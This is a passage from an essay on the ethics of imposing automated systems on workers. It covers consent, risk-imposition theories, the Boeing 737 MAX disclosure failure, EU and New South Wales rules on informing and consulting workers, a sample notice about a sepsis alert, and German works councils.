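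Better evidence comes from cases where safety improved for some outside reason. If the theory is right, pay should then fall. California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random, and injuries there dropped by 9%, but Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found no clear change in payroll. Lee and Taylor (2019) did find that hourly pay in American factories fell by 2% to 3% after inspections, although the cost of repairs might explain that. When Germany banned smoking in bars and restaurants, the daily earnings of marginal part-time staff there fell by 2.5%. Charles Brown concluded in 1980 that there was "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* quotes this verdict with approval, and it still seems about right.

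Where the theory does hold, it complicates the claim that robots benefit workers. If robots prevent broken bones, the part of a picker's wage that compensates her for the risk of such injuries should shrink over time, so the company gains part of the benefit of her added safety through lower pay.

The closest evidence on machines introduced after a worker has taken the job comes from a new danger that appeared in existing jobs. *Do Workers Undervalue COVID-19 Risk?* (Gian, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) compared wages with the occupations on American death certificates for 2020 and 2021. Jobs with one more COVID-19 death per 1,000 workers paid $24 a week more, while jobs with one more death per 1,000 from other workplace causes paid $320 more. The COVID-19 premium comes to $1,248 a year per worker, or about $1.25 million across 1,000 workers for one expected death. The other premium implies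 about $18 million. The researchers think workers badly underestimated or undervalued the new risk, but wages may also just adjust slowly. In either case, pay barely responded to a danger that was in the news every day, so it is hard to believe that it responds promptly to a faster picking target. Studies of deaths also do not measure the harm a picker is most likely to suffer, which is a bad shoulder.

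Even full payment would not amount to consent. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window and leaves enough money to replace it has paid for the damage without getting the neighbour's permission.

### Workers whose employer did not choose the system

Everything so far assumes that the worker has a contract with the deployer. The officer in the junction has none with Waymo, so the wage argument fails for her even in theory. If she resigns, she hurts her police force rather than Waymo. If the city pays her extra for dangerous duty, taxpayers cover a risk that Waymo creates, and that extra pay gives Waymo no reason to make its cars safer.

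When the officer chose to work in traffic, she agreed with the city to face certain dangers, but she didn't give third parties permission to create new ones. Similarly, a lifeguard who agrees to rescue swimmers hasn't agreed to people pushing them in. Courts in many American states, however, reason roughly that people who choose dangerous work accept its dangers. Under the *firefighter's rule*, firefighters and police officers often can't sue the person whose carelessness caused the emergency they attended.

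An agency picker falls somewhere between the nurse and the officer. She has a contract, but it is with the agency, which neither bought the robots nor set their pace, and the warehouse can send her back if she is slow.

The argument from consent is strongest for someone like an experienced nurse who has several job offers, knows how each hospital uses its software, and joins after the software is in place. Most affected workers are not in that position.

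### Imposing risk without consent

Even if workers haven't consented to the risks of an automated system, it doesn't follow that their employers have wronged them. Every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed, nobody could drive to work or cook with gas in a block of flats, and a hospital could not adjust an alert until every nurse agreed. Something other than consent must justify most risks, and philosophers disagree about what.

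Their answers are easiest to compare using the invented warehouse in which robots add about 4.8 non-severe injuries for each severe one they prevent. Suppose the pickers neither expected the robots nor agreed to them.

The simplest answer is to add up all the good and bad effects and see whether the total improves. For the pickers alone, that depends on how much worse a severe injury is than a non-severe one. But the total also includes the company's savings and the convenience of its many customers. If enough of them get their parcels a day sooner, their convenience can outweigh almost any number of sore shoulders in the total. Regulators who compare costs and benefits this way often price injuries and deaths with the same shaky wage studies.

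The figures also have to be available before anyone can add them up. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, an essay by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, points out that almost no real decision comes with exact probabilities, and that people who treat them as known have chosen to simplify the problem. A company can calculate the robots' injury rate after four years of records, but it can only guess at that rate on the day it installs them.

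Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless there is a good enough reason to set it aside. The reason he accepts is an exchange of risks and benefits. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each of them gains from being allowed to drive. On his account, a risk is acceptable when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed, and benefits to other people are not enough.

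In the warehouse, then, parcels count as a benefit only if the pickers gain something from them. If a picker would accept the higher chance of a sprain in return for the lower chance of a fracture, the robots may work to her advantage. It is harder to say whether the exchange is fair, because the company gets the extra speed and the pickers get the extra strain. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for troubling combinations. One obvious example is someone who decides and benefits without being exposed, which describes warehouse managers who set targets from an office fairly well.

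### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon also refuses to add up small benefits. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He considers each person's objection separately. In his best-known example, a worker named Jones is lying injured in the transmitter room of a television station with electrical equipment on his arm, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks Jones's colleagues must rescue him at once, even if the viewers' combined pleasure would outweigh his pain, because no single viewer has nearly as much at stake.

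A picker whose shoulder is ruined has a much stronger objection than a customer whose parcel comes a day late, however many customers there are. But some pickers also have a strong objection to removing the robots, because more people would break bones without them. Scanlon expects people to take reasonable precautions, not to avoid every risk, and the obvious precaution is to keep the robots and lower the target. That should preserve most of the benefit, since the robots prevent severe injuries mainly by taking over the lifting and walking. A principle that let the company refuse to lower the target would be easy to reject, unless the slower pace meant that pickers lost their jobs or a good part of their wages.

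Before the robots arrive, nobody knows who will get hurt, so it matters whether people's objections depend on their chances or on what actually happens to them. Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and social risk* that they depend on chances, which philosophers call the *ex ante* view. He imagines a million children facing a deadly virus. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed limb. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks it permissible to choose the second vaccine for everyone because it is the better bet for each child, even though about a thousand children will die. By the same reasoning, if the new mix of injuries is a better bet for each picker, none of them can object to the robots, including the ones who later get hurt.

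The alternative is to judge by outcomes, or *ex post*. In a company with thousands of pickers, somebody will break a bone with or without robots, so the worst individual outcome is about equally bad either way. When claims are equally serious, Scanlon lets the number of people on each side decide. Fewer people are severely injured with the robots, so judging by outcomes probably favours using them too.

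The two approaches differ more over what should happen after a worker is injured. As *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out, someone who looks only at chances has trouble explaining why society should compensate the victims of a useful but risky practice. The picker with the ruined shoulder faced good odds and was injured anyway. Her good odds seem a poor reason to leave her with the bill, but in the United States she may well get one. The Economic Policy Institute reports that between half and three-quarters of eligible injured workers receive the cash benefits due to them, and those benefits replace less than a fifth of lost wages.

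Looking only at people's chances, as *ex ante* views do, also gives a company a reason not to find out who is most at risk. Amazon's economists suggested that some workers were frailer than others. If the company identified those pickers, they would know that the robots were a bad bet for them and could object, but if it never looked, every picker would seem to have the same chances and nobody could object. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, criticises *ex ante* views for letting information about who people are matter in this way, and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. That suits people who work beside the same machine for years, because even a picker who is never hurt has spent her shifts worrying about her back, and it isn't enough to tell an injured picker that the odds were good.

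### Being subject to unchecked power

Suppose the robots reduce every kind of injury. The pickers would then have little to complain about under total benefit, Hansson's exchange or Scanlon's test. But a manager could still double their target tomorrow without giving a reason, and the pickers would have no way to challenge it.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this is already a loss of freedom. His best-known definition, which O'Shea discusses in *Are Workers Dominated?*, is that someone *dominates* another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices she is in a position to make. He dominates her even if he never interferes, just as a kind master still dominates his slave. Because people argued about the word "arbitrary", Pettit now speaks of exposure to another's power of "uncontrolled interference".

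Anderson applies this tradition to firms. She considers a firm a kind of government because bosses give orders and punish disobedience. Ordinary workers have no say in how it is run. Most new employees never negotiate; somebody hands them a uniform or a mop and tells them when to turn up, and the law sets the other terms. Anderson replies to Alchian and Demsetz that, by their reasoning, Franco was not a dictator, because Spaniards could emigrate. A boss who fires a worker takes away her job, but a grocer still has his shop when a customer goes elsewhere.

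She still thinks large firms need some hierarchy, but wants to limit it by giving workers more voice and rights they cannot sign away. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, she puts most weight on voice because easier exit and firmer rights can stop employers from tyrannising workers without making employers answerable to them. Other theorists who share Pettit's idea of freedom disagree about how much protection workers need. Breen's *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* describes Pettit and Frank Lovett's view that existing regulation would be enough if an unconditional basic income made it easy to quit. Few workers have such an income, so the dispute does little to help employers for now.

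Hsieh asks for less than Anderson does. He defends workers' basic right to protection from severe interference that their own interests do little or nothing to justify. They could get that protection by contesting managers' decisions inside the firm, or partly through legal remedies. He denies that they have a basic right to run the firm. A target would pass his test if a manager could defend it to the pickers, for example because it goes with longer breaks, but not if it was set with no regard for their backs.

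Hsieh's test fits a warehouse better than a hospital. A sepsis alert that saves patients while wearing out nurses is hard to justify by the nurses' own interests, but it would be odd to call it arbitrary. Hsieh means the test only for severe interference, which may exclude most alerts, but the example shows that the test must give some weight to other people's interests.

Domination also fits the traffic officer only loosely. Waymo gives her no orders, and California's regulators have shown that they can restrict where its cars go. Her complaint is closer to Hansson's, that someone else decides about a risk she bears. If the company's crash figures are right, the cars may well benefit her overall. But Waymo could reduce the remaining danger with a software update that would place little burden on its passengers, and Scanlon's reasonable precautions would include such an update.

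### Why managers should often decide

The usual defence of managers' authority starts from the need for coordination. If each nurse chose which alerts deserved a visit, the rapid response team could not plan its night, and much of the benefit of a common protocol would be lost. Anderson herself accepts that groups without anyone in charge waste time settling who does what and struggle to deal with shirkers. But coordination requires only that somebody decide. The philosopher Christopher McMahon, whom Hsieh discusses, also traces managers' authority to their coordinating role, and concludes that the people being coordinated should presumably share that authority.

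Ownership gives the company a good claim to decide whether to buy robots, since its investors lose money if the robots fail. Its claim to decide how fast workers must move beside them is weaker, because the company does not own the workers.

Accountability is a better argument. If a patient dies because staff ignored a correct alert, the hospital has to answer for it, and it would be unfair to hold the hospital responsible for decisions that its staff could block. The argument is weaker for injuries to workers. Mas notes that in the United States workers' compensation insurance typically replaces lawsuits against employers, and that premiums only partly depend on an employer's own record. A warehouse that hurts more people than its competitors therefore doesn't bear the full cost.

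The best argument for letting employers impose these systems concerns people who are neither managers nor workers. In the large Saudi trial, a simple sepsis alert reduced deaths in hospital, and nurses should not be able to vote to remove such an alert because they find it tiresome. Patients also bear risks that nobody asked them to accept, including the risk that a nurse overrides a correct alert. Airline passengers likewise depend on pilots obeying the collision-avoidance system. A customer's interest in getting a phone charger a day sooner is much weaker, so an argument that justifies a hospital's authority over alerts may not justify a warehouse's authority over the pace of work.

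Managers are also imperfect representatives of the public. A hospital manager has a budget to meet, and he is neither a patient nor one of the nurses who answer the alerts. The interests of patients justify letting him make the final decision about most systems, but only if he first learns what nurses know and gives reasons for his decision.

### What each view implies for information, voice and override

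| Basis | Information | Voice | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent through the job | Known risks, before hiring and when systems change | None beyond individual bargaining and the freedom to leave | Whatever the contract allows |
| Total benefit | Whatever improves results | Consultation, where workers know things that managers don't | Where it improves results on average |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Risks and benefits for each exposed group, including outsiders | A way to show that the exchange is unfair | Where exposed people would otherwise get a bad deal |
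| Scanlon's reasonable rejection | Enough to raise a specific objection | A hearing for the worst affected, though not necessarily a vote | Where serious harm threatens and stopping costs others much less |
| Freedom from domination | Reasons for decisions and ways to contest them | A right to contest, and for some theorists co-determination | Limits on commands, with checks on the worker's own power over others |

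Even the view most favourable to employers shares the agreement on information. A company that relies on its workers' consent has to tell them what it knows about the risks, because they can't consent to risks they don't know about. Someone who cares only about total benefit would also have reason to inform them, because workers who know what a system is supposed to do are more likely to notice when it does something else.

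The views differ more sharply on whether workers should have a say, though none clearly gives them a veto over every new system. Someone who judges by total benefit would consult pickers about the target only if their answers were likely to improve it. Hansson and Scanlon would want to hear from the pickers who bear the physical strain, and from workers like the traffic officer, whom no staff meeting would include. Anderson and Hsieh would add that the pickers need some way to challenge the answer they get.

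Whether workers should be able to override a system depends more on the particular case than on which theory one accepts. When a machine is about to crush someone's hand, stopping it loses a few minutes of production, and every view except a very literal reading of the employment contract supports letting the nearest worker stop it. Many legal systems recognise a similar right to refuse dangerous work. Overriding a sepsis alert is different, because a mistake may kill a patient who had no part in the decision. The case for letting a nurse override the alert depends on how often she is right when her judgment differs from the software's output, and on whether someone can check her decision in time.

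## What workers need to be told

A nurse deciding whether to act on a sepsis alert needs some idea of how often the software is wrong, and about which patients. She can't learn that from one ward, but the hospital or the developer may already know it. Every view of what employers owe their workers gives them some reason to tell her. How much they should tell her, and when, depends on what she can do with the information.

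### What the information is for

At the most basic level, workers need this information to predict what a machine will do. A picker who knows that a robot flashes amber before it turns can step back in time. If the officer in the junction had known that a Waymo car might set off when something blocked its view of her, she could have tried to stay in sight or kept well clear of its path.

Information also helps workers notice when a system has failed. A low sepsis score is reassuring only if the software is receiving the patient's blood results. A nurse who knows that the score ignores blood tests whenever the laboratory link is down will watch her patients more closely during an outage. Workers who may have to stop a machine need to know which button to press, what happens to a raised load when the power goes off, and who may restart the machine.

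Workers can also object to a system before their employer adopts it, if they hear about it early enough. Once a hospital has signed a five-year contract, a nurse who points out that the software doesn't account for dialysis is mostly asking for a workaround.

These uses suggest seven things to disclose, but workers on shift and their representatives need them in different detail.

| Subject | For the worker on shift | For representatives judging the system |
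|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system does and what staff must do with its output | Why the deployer chose it and how it will measure success |
| Limits | Patients, places or loads the system can't handle | Test results by ward or site, and what nobody tested |
| Known failures | The likeliest few, and what they look like | Records of faults, injuries and near misses |
| Signals | Lights, sounds or messages that come before it acts | Evidence that people notice and understand them |
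| Stopping it | How to stop it and what happens next | How often staff stopped or overrode it, and the results |
| Responsibility | Someone who will answer during the shift | Who must fix faults under the deployer's contract with the developer |
| Last update | What will behave differently today | Earlier versions and the tests before each change |

A nurse preparing medicines can't use forty pages of test results, and a representative can't judge a system from a laminated card.

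Deployers easily forget to tell workers when a system changes. After Epic redesigned its sepsis model, nurses could no longer rely on what they had learned about how the old one behaved. In guidance from July 2026, Safe Work Australia, which drafts the country's model safety laws, advises businesses to review their safety measures before a software update or other change that is likely to bring new risks. A health and safety representative elected by co-workers can request a review if the business hasn't done one properly.

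Most of the table concerns how a system behaves, which people can test without understanding the mechanism. Some developers will object that they can't explain their own systems, and nobody does know in detail how a large machine-learning model arrives at a particular output. But pharmacologists still argue about how paracetamol relieves pain, and the leaflet can give the maximum dose anyway. The Michigan researchers found the weakness in Epic's first model by comparing its scores with patients' records, and a nurse could have used that finding without knowing how the model worked. Tests can miss a failure that nobody thought to look for, so the notice should also list the kinds of patient the tests left out.

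### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of workers not being told about a system is the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The automation involved followed fixed rules that engineers had written, with no machine learning, so Boeing could have explained it fully.

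The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose was high, the engines produced extra lift, which made the controls feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. To offset this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds later. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

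Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, and in 2016 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, agreed to the omission. The FAA's training specialists believed that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions, because Boeing had not told them that it had extended the system to low speeds. That change also raised the maximum tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots also did not know that pulling back on the control column, which stopped automatic nose-down movement on earlier 737s, would not stop MCAS.

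On the Lion Air flight, a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than twenty times before handing over to the first officer, who soon lost control. Indonesia's final accident report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, and concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for the crew to respond properly. Ethiopia's interim report in March 2020 found the training for pilots moving to the MAX inadequate.

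The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had a commercial reason for saying little, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the airline's pilots needed simulator training to fly it. The committee also found that a warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

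The airlines deployed MCAS but knew as little about it as their pilots did, because the developer had not told them. A law requiring employers to pass on what they know would therefore not have helped the pilots.

It is less clear that disclosure would have prevented the crashes. The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They had never heard of MCAS either, but they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Before the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and sent them a bulletin on how to respond. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was going so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators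 thought the final Ethiopian report should have covered the crew's performance more fully.

The bulletin was no substitute for a safer aircraft. Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in 2020, it required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and limit how far it could push the nose down, as well as a revised manual and simulator training. European machinery law has long put such measures in a sensible order. Manufacturers must first design out the danger, then guard against what remains, and only then warn people about the rest. If a deployer already knows of an affordable fix, a warning isn't enough to meet its duty.

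### Chemical labels

Manufacturers already have to disclose the dangers of most workplace chemicals. The Hazard Communication Standard, which American regulators adopted in 1983, requires manufacturers and importers to assess a chemical's hazards, label the container and supply a detailed safety data sheet. The employer must train workers and keep the sheets available to them on every shift. A worker pouring solvent sees a flame symbol and a short warning on the label, while a safety representative can look up exposure limits in the data sheet. If the manufacturer learns of a significant new hazard, it must update the sheet within three months.

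The standard also lets a manufacturer keep the exact identity of an ingredient as a trade secret, but not what the ingredient does to people. In an emergency, the manufacturer must identify the ingredient to the treating doctor or nurse immediately. Otherwise, health professionals, workers and their representatives can ask for it in writing if they show a health need and agree to keep it confidential. A similar rule would suit software. Without publishing any code, Waymo could tell police that its cars may start moving when something blocks their view of an officer. A hospital could give test results to a workers' representative who had promised not to pass them to a rival developer.

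A harder problem is that people may not read what they are given. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and almost all of them missed the clause. Anne-Marie Nicol and colleagues (2008) reviewed studies of chemical data sheets and found that many sheets were inaccurate or incomplete, and that technical language made them hard to understand. In November 2018, the Wall Street Journal reported that a senior Boeing official had made a similar argument for telling pilots less, saying the company had not wanted to inundate average pilots with too much information.

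This is a good reason to keep notices short and put the most urgent facts where people need them, such as on the alert itself, but it doesn't justify leaving out a function that can fly the aircraft into the ground. The long document can be useful even if most workers never open it, because one representative who reads it carefully can question the hospital on behalf of a thousand nurses.

Software is harder to label than chemicals in one respect, because a developer can change a robot's behaviour overnight, while the contents of a drum of solvent stay the same. After such a change, three months would be far too long for workers to wait for a new notice.

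### Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind, but it requires much less information than a chemical label gives. Under Article 26(7), employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. The full text, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires employers to disclose only that workers "will be subject to the use" of the system, so on a narrow reading an employer could comply with a single sentence.

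Other parts of the Act require more, but they don't always cover the same people. Developers must give deployers instructions that cover a system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Deployers must give the people they assign to oversee the system the training and authority to do it. If a deployer has reason to think normal use of the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend that use and inform the developer and the authorities. Article 26(7) itself does not require an employer to show the developer's instructions to everyone who works around the system.

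The high-risk category has two main parts. The first is a list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which includes software that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour. A program that tracks a picker's speed would normally belong there. The second covers AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, and would probably include most sepsis software. A picker whose speed the software measures is plainly "subject to" it, but a hospital could argue that a sepsis alert is used on the patient and not on the nurse.

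None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a private hospital could buy another copy of an old, unchanged sepsis system in 2029 and owe its nurses no notice under Article 26(7). Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

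The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, because the Commission must write comparable requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's rules on design, quality control, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 26, so an employer may have to tell a picker about the software that measures her speed but, under these rules, not about the AI that steers the robot next to her.

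Even the Act's general duty on training is now weaker. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. The amended article states that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

*Recital 92*, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), leaves in place employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers about decisions to use AI. Under a 2002 directive, for example, larger employers must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change work substantially. That is usually more useful to representatives than the sentence Article 26(7) requires.

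None of these duties would help a traffic officer, but California's rules for driverless cars offer a better model. They require the manufacturer to prepare a plan that tells police and other first responders how to tell whether a car is driving itself, how to reach a remote operator and how to move the car out of the road. The manufacturer must update the plan at least once a year, which is not often enough for software that can change in a week.

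### The New South Wales Act

The Australian state of New South Wales has taken a different approach with its Digital Work Systems Act of 2026, which focuses on making systems safe and helps unions inspect them. The Act defines a *digital work system* as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform, a definition broad enough to include a spreadsheet that draws up the rota.

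SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, sets out two main duties. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It owes the same duty when a system allocates work, and must consider whether that allocation creates a risk of excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive monitoring or unlawful discrimination. The first duty covers workers whose activities the business influences or directs, so a warehouse could owe it to an agency picker, but neither duty requires the warehouse to give her a notice.

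Instead, a union official with a safety permit who suspects a breach can require the business to provide "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect the relevant system. Officials already had the right to inspect such systems, as SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains. That right is of little use to someone who cannot log in, and the new power is meant to solve that problem. A company that refuses to help can be fined up to A$66,770, and an individual up to A$13,310, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

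The official must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice before an inspection. The upper house added this rule to the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) after the lower house had passed the bill without it. The notice gives a business time to find someone who understands the system. It also gives a manager time to lower a target before the inspection, so the official needs records of past settings as well as current ones. The EU's AI Act has a useful rule requiring deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months.

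Employers worry about what officials will see when they inspect these systems. Greenwood's *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (2026), written for the employers' group Business NSW, gives the example of builders who run their whole business through one portal. An official checking how the software allocates work might also learn the builder's profit margin on wages, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning. A union could use the second fact in a dispute, so the worry is reasonable. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* replies that the power to inspect is tied to safety concerns and does not give unions unlimited control over a company's technology. Ashurst's *Australia's first specific safety laws* also notes that a business can already refuse to let an official inspect or copy a document if that would break another law. The simplest further safeguard would be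 a view of the system that shows targets, workloads and changes to them but hides prices and unrelated schedules.

AIHS, the profession's main safety body, has a more basic criticism. Its *Calls for NSW Government to Rethink New Digital Safety Laws for Workplaces* (2026) calls the bill "fundamentally flawed" because it treats technology as a unique hazard and ignores the underlying cause, poor work design. The institute is right that a supervisor can set a harmful pace too, but a target hidden in software is harder for a picker to challenge than one her supervisor has to defend in person. That is a good reason for special rules on inspection.

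Most of the Act is not yet in force. It received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for developing guidelines on the inspection power started then. The regulator planned two rounds of discussion with selected groups, then four to six weeks of public consultation. The inspection power cannot start until at least a month after the guidelines are published, and the government must also set a start date for the employers' duties. In late July the law firm HSF Kramer still described the changes as "impending".

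National law may also come to match the state's. A review of Australia's model safety laws, published on 19 October 2026, calls for a national strategy on AI that covers the allocation and intensity of work, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, by the ACTU, the national union federation. The ACTU welcomed the review's support for stronger consultation rights. If new model laws cover substantially the same matters as the New South Wales Act, the state's minister must review the Act. Safe Work Australia says the existing model laws already require designers to give businesses adequate information about a product's hazards and how to control them. That duty matters because employers can't tell workers about hazards that the developer has withheld from them, as the 737 MAX showed.

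### A sample notice

The following notice is for nurses on a ward that uses a sepsis alert. The hospital, the software and all the figures are invented. The notice covers the hospital's fluid protocol as well as the software, since it was the protocol that endangered Adam Hart's patient. Staff would get the notice two weeks before the new version of the software starts, and their representatives would get the test results before the hospital decides to install it.

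Suppose a hospital ward starts using version 4.2 of a sepsis alert on 1 March. Staff should be told that the software estimates each adult patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from vital signs and blood results. An orange banner means the risk is high and they should check the patient, but they should not start fluids because of the banner alone. They should also be told that the software doesn't account for dialysis or heart failure, and that the hospital hasn't tested it on pregnant patients. In the hospital's test on 4,000 stays, four out of five alerts were false and the software missed one in four cases of sepsis, so staff who are worried about a patient with no banner should call the doctor as usual. A grey banner means the software isn't receiving results, and staff should then ignore the last score and follow the paper checklist. Once they have checked a patient, they can press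 "Disagree" and give a reason, without asking permission. If the fluid protocol looks unsafe for that patient, they should hold the fluid and call the doctor at once. They need to know that the sepsis lead is on extension 5500 day and night, and that the hospital remains responsible for the software's faults, including those it has told them about. They should be warned that version 4.2 takes readings directly from bedside monitors, so there will be more false alerts when patients move about. Finally, they should be told that their safety representative has the full test results and the fault log.

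## A say in whether and how the system is used

By the time nurses receive a notice like this one, someone has already bought the software, set the score at which the banner turns orange and written the fluid protocol. Whether the nurses influenced these main decisions depends on how strong a say they had and how early they had it.

### From being told to holding a veto

| Degree | When it usually applies | Who speaks for workers | If workers disagree |
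|---|---|---|---|
| Being told | Shortly before roll-out or a change | Nobody | The deployer goes ahead |
| Being consulted | Design and trial, sometimes purchase | Elected representatives, a safety committee or a union | The deployer considers their objections and may still go ahead |
| Bargaining | When a contract comes up for renewal, or before working conditions change | A recognised union | The union may strike, and the employer may eventually impose its terms |
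| Agreement required | Before introduction and major changes | A works council or union | An outside body decides |
| Veto | Before purchase or introduction | Usually a union | The system stays out |

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act only requires employers to tell workers that an AI system will be used. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers slightly more, because it lets a union raise concerns in a joint committee. However, the university rejected a clause the union had proposed and kept the right to use AI "in its sole discretion".

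The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety already requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety, starting at the planning stage.

Workers can use bargaining to make it expensive for the employer to refuse their demands. An American employer must negotiate in good faith with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, though neither side has to agree. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its last offer, and the union can usually strike. American courts leave many investment decisions to management, so a union may have a right to bargain over how new software affects its members but not over whether the employer buys it.

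Under a rule requiring agreement, the employer can't impose its offer on its own, but an outside body can still decide against the workers. A veto is stronger because nobody can overrule them. Nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, may have won something close to a veto. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that, according to National Nurses United, their 2024 contract keeps AI out unless the union approves it. The hospital did not comment.

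### When workers are heard

A nurse's objections have the most influence before the hospital signs a contract. During a trial, she can help decide what would count as failure before the results are in. After roll-out, she can usually influence only settings and training. New South Wales's new power for union officials to inspect systems also helps mainly once a system is running.

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health group, and its unions disagreed in their 2026 talks over how early the unions should be involved in AI projects. MIT Sloan (2026) describes this as the most significant tension in the negotiations. The unions wanted to take part from the moment somebody defined the problem AI was supposed to solve. Managers doubted this was feasible, because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organisation made their own technology decisions. The two sides settled on a national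 task force, with five members from each side, to oversee large projects, combined with a bottom-up strategy.

Confidentiality is the easier problem, since representatives can promise not to disclose a developer's prices. Decisions scattered across departments are harder, because a task force can't discuss a tool that one department has bought without telling anyone. Unions therefore need notice as well as a seat on the task force. 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025), a bargaining proposal to Kaleida Health in New York State, asked for notice of major new technology and access to staff who understood it.

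It is easy to forget to plan for withdrawing a system. If a trial ends automatically on a fixed date, managers have to justify continuing it, rather than nurses having to persuade the hospital to remove something that everybody has got used to.

### German works councils

Germany has the best-known law requiring agreement. Under its Works Constitution Act, employees of a private workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a *works council*, which represents both union members and non-members. Suppose a warehouse company there wants software that assigns items to pickers and times each pick.

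The company must give the works council the relevant documents and tell it about its plans early enough for objections to influence them. Since 2021 this part of the Act has mentioned AI. The council can also bring in an outside expert at the company's expense. It normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee, and a labour court can decide if they don't.

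Up to this point the council only has a right to be consulted. The company needs the council's agreement if the software falls under section 87 of the Act, which covers, among other things, technical equipment designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to equipment that can monitor workers, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied it to an Excel attendance list. Software that times every pick clearly qualifies. But when a works council tried to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, a Hamburg court ruled in January 2024 that the monitoring provision did not apply, because the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts.

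If the company and the council agree, they sign a works agreement that binds the company. It might let supervisors see a team's average speed but not each picker's. If they can't agree, either side can call in a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair who votes only to break a tie. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, although a court can overturn it. Until there is an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a court to stop the company from using the software.

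Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice. On matters where the law requires both sides to agree, the old terms still apply until new ones replace them, so the company can't end them just by giving notice.

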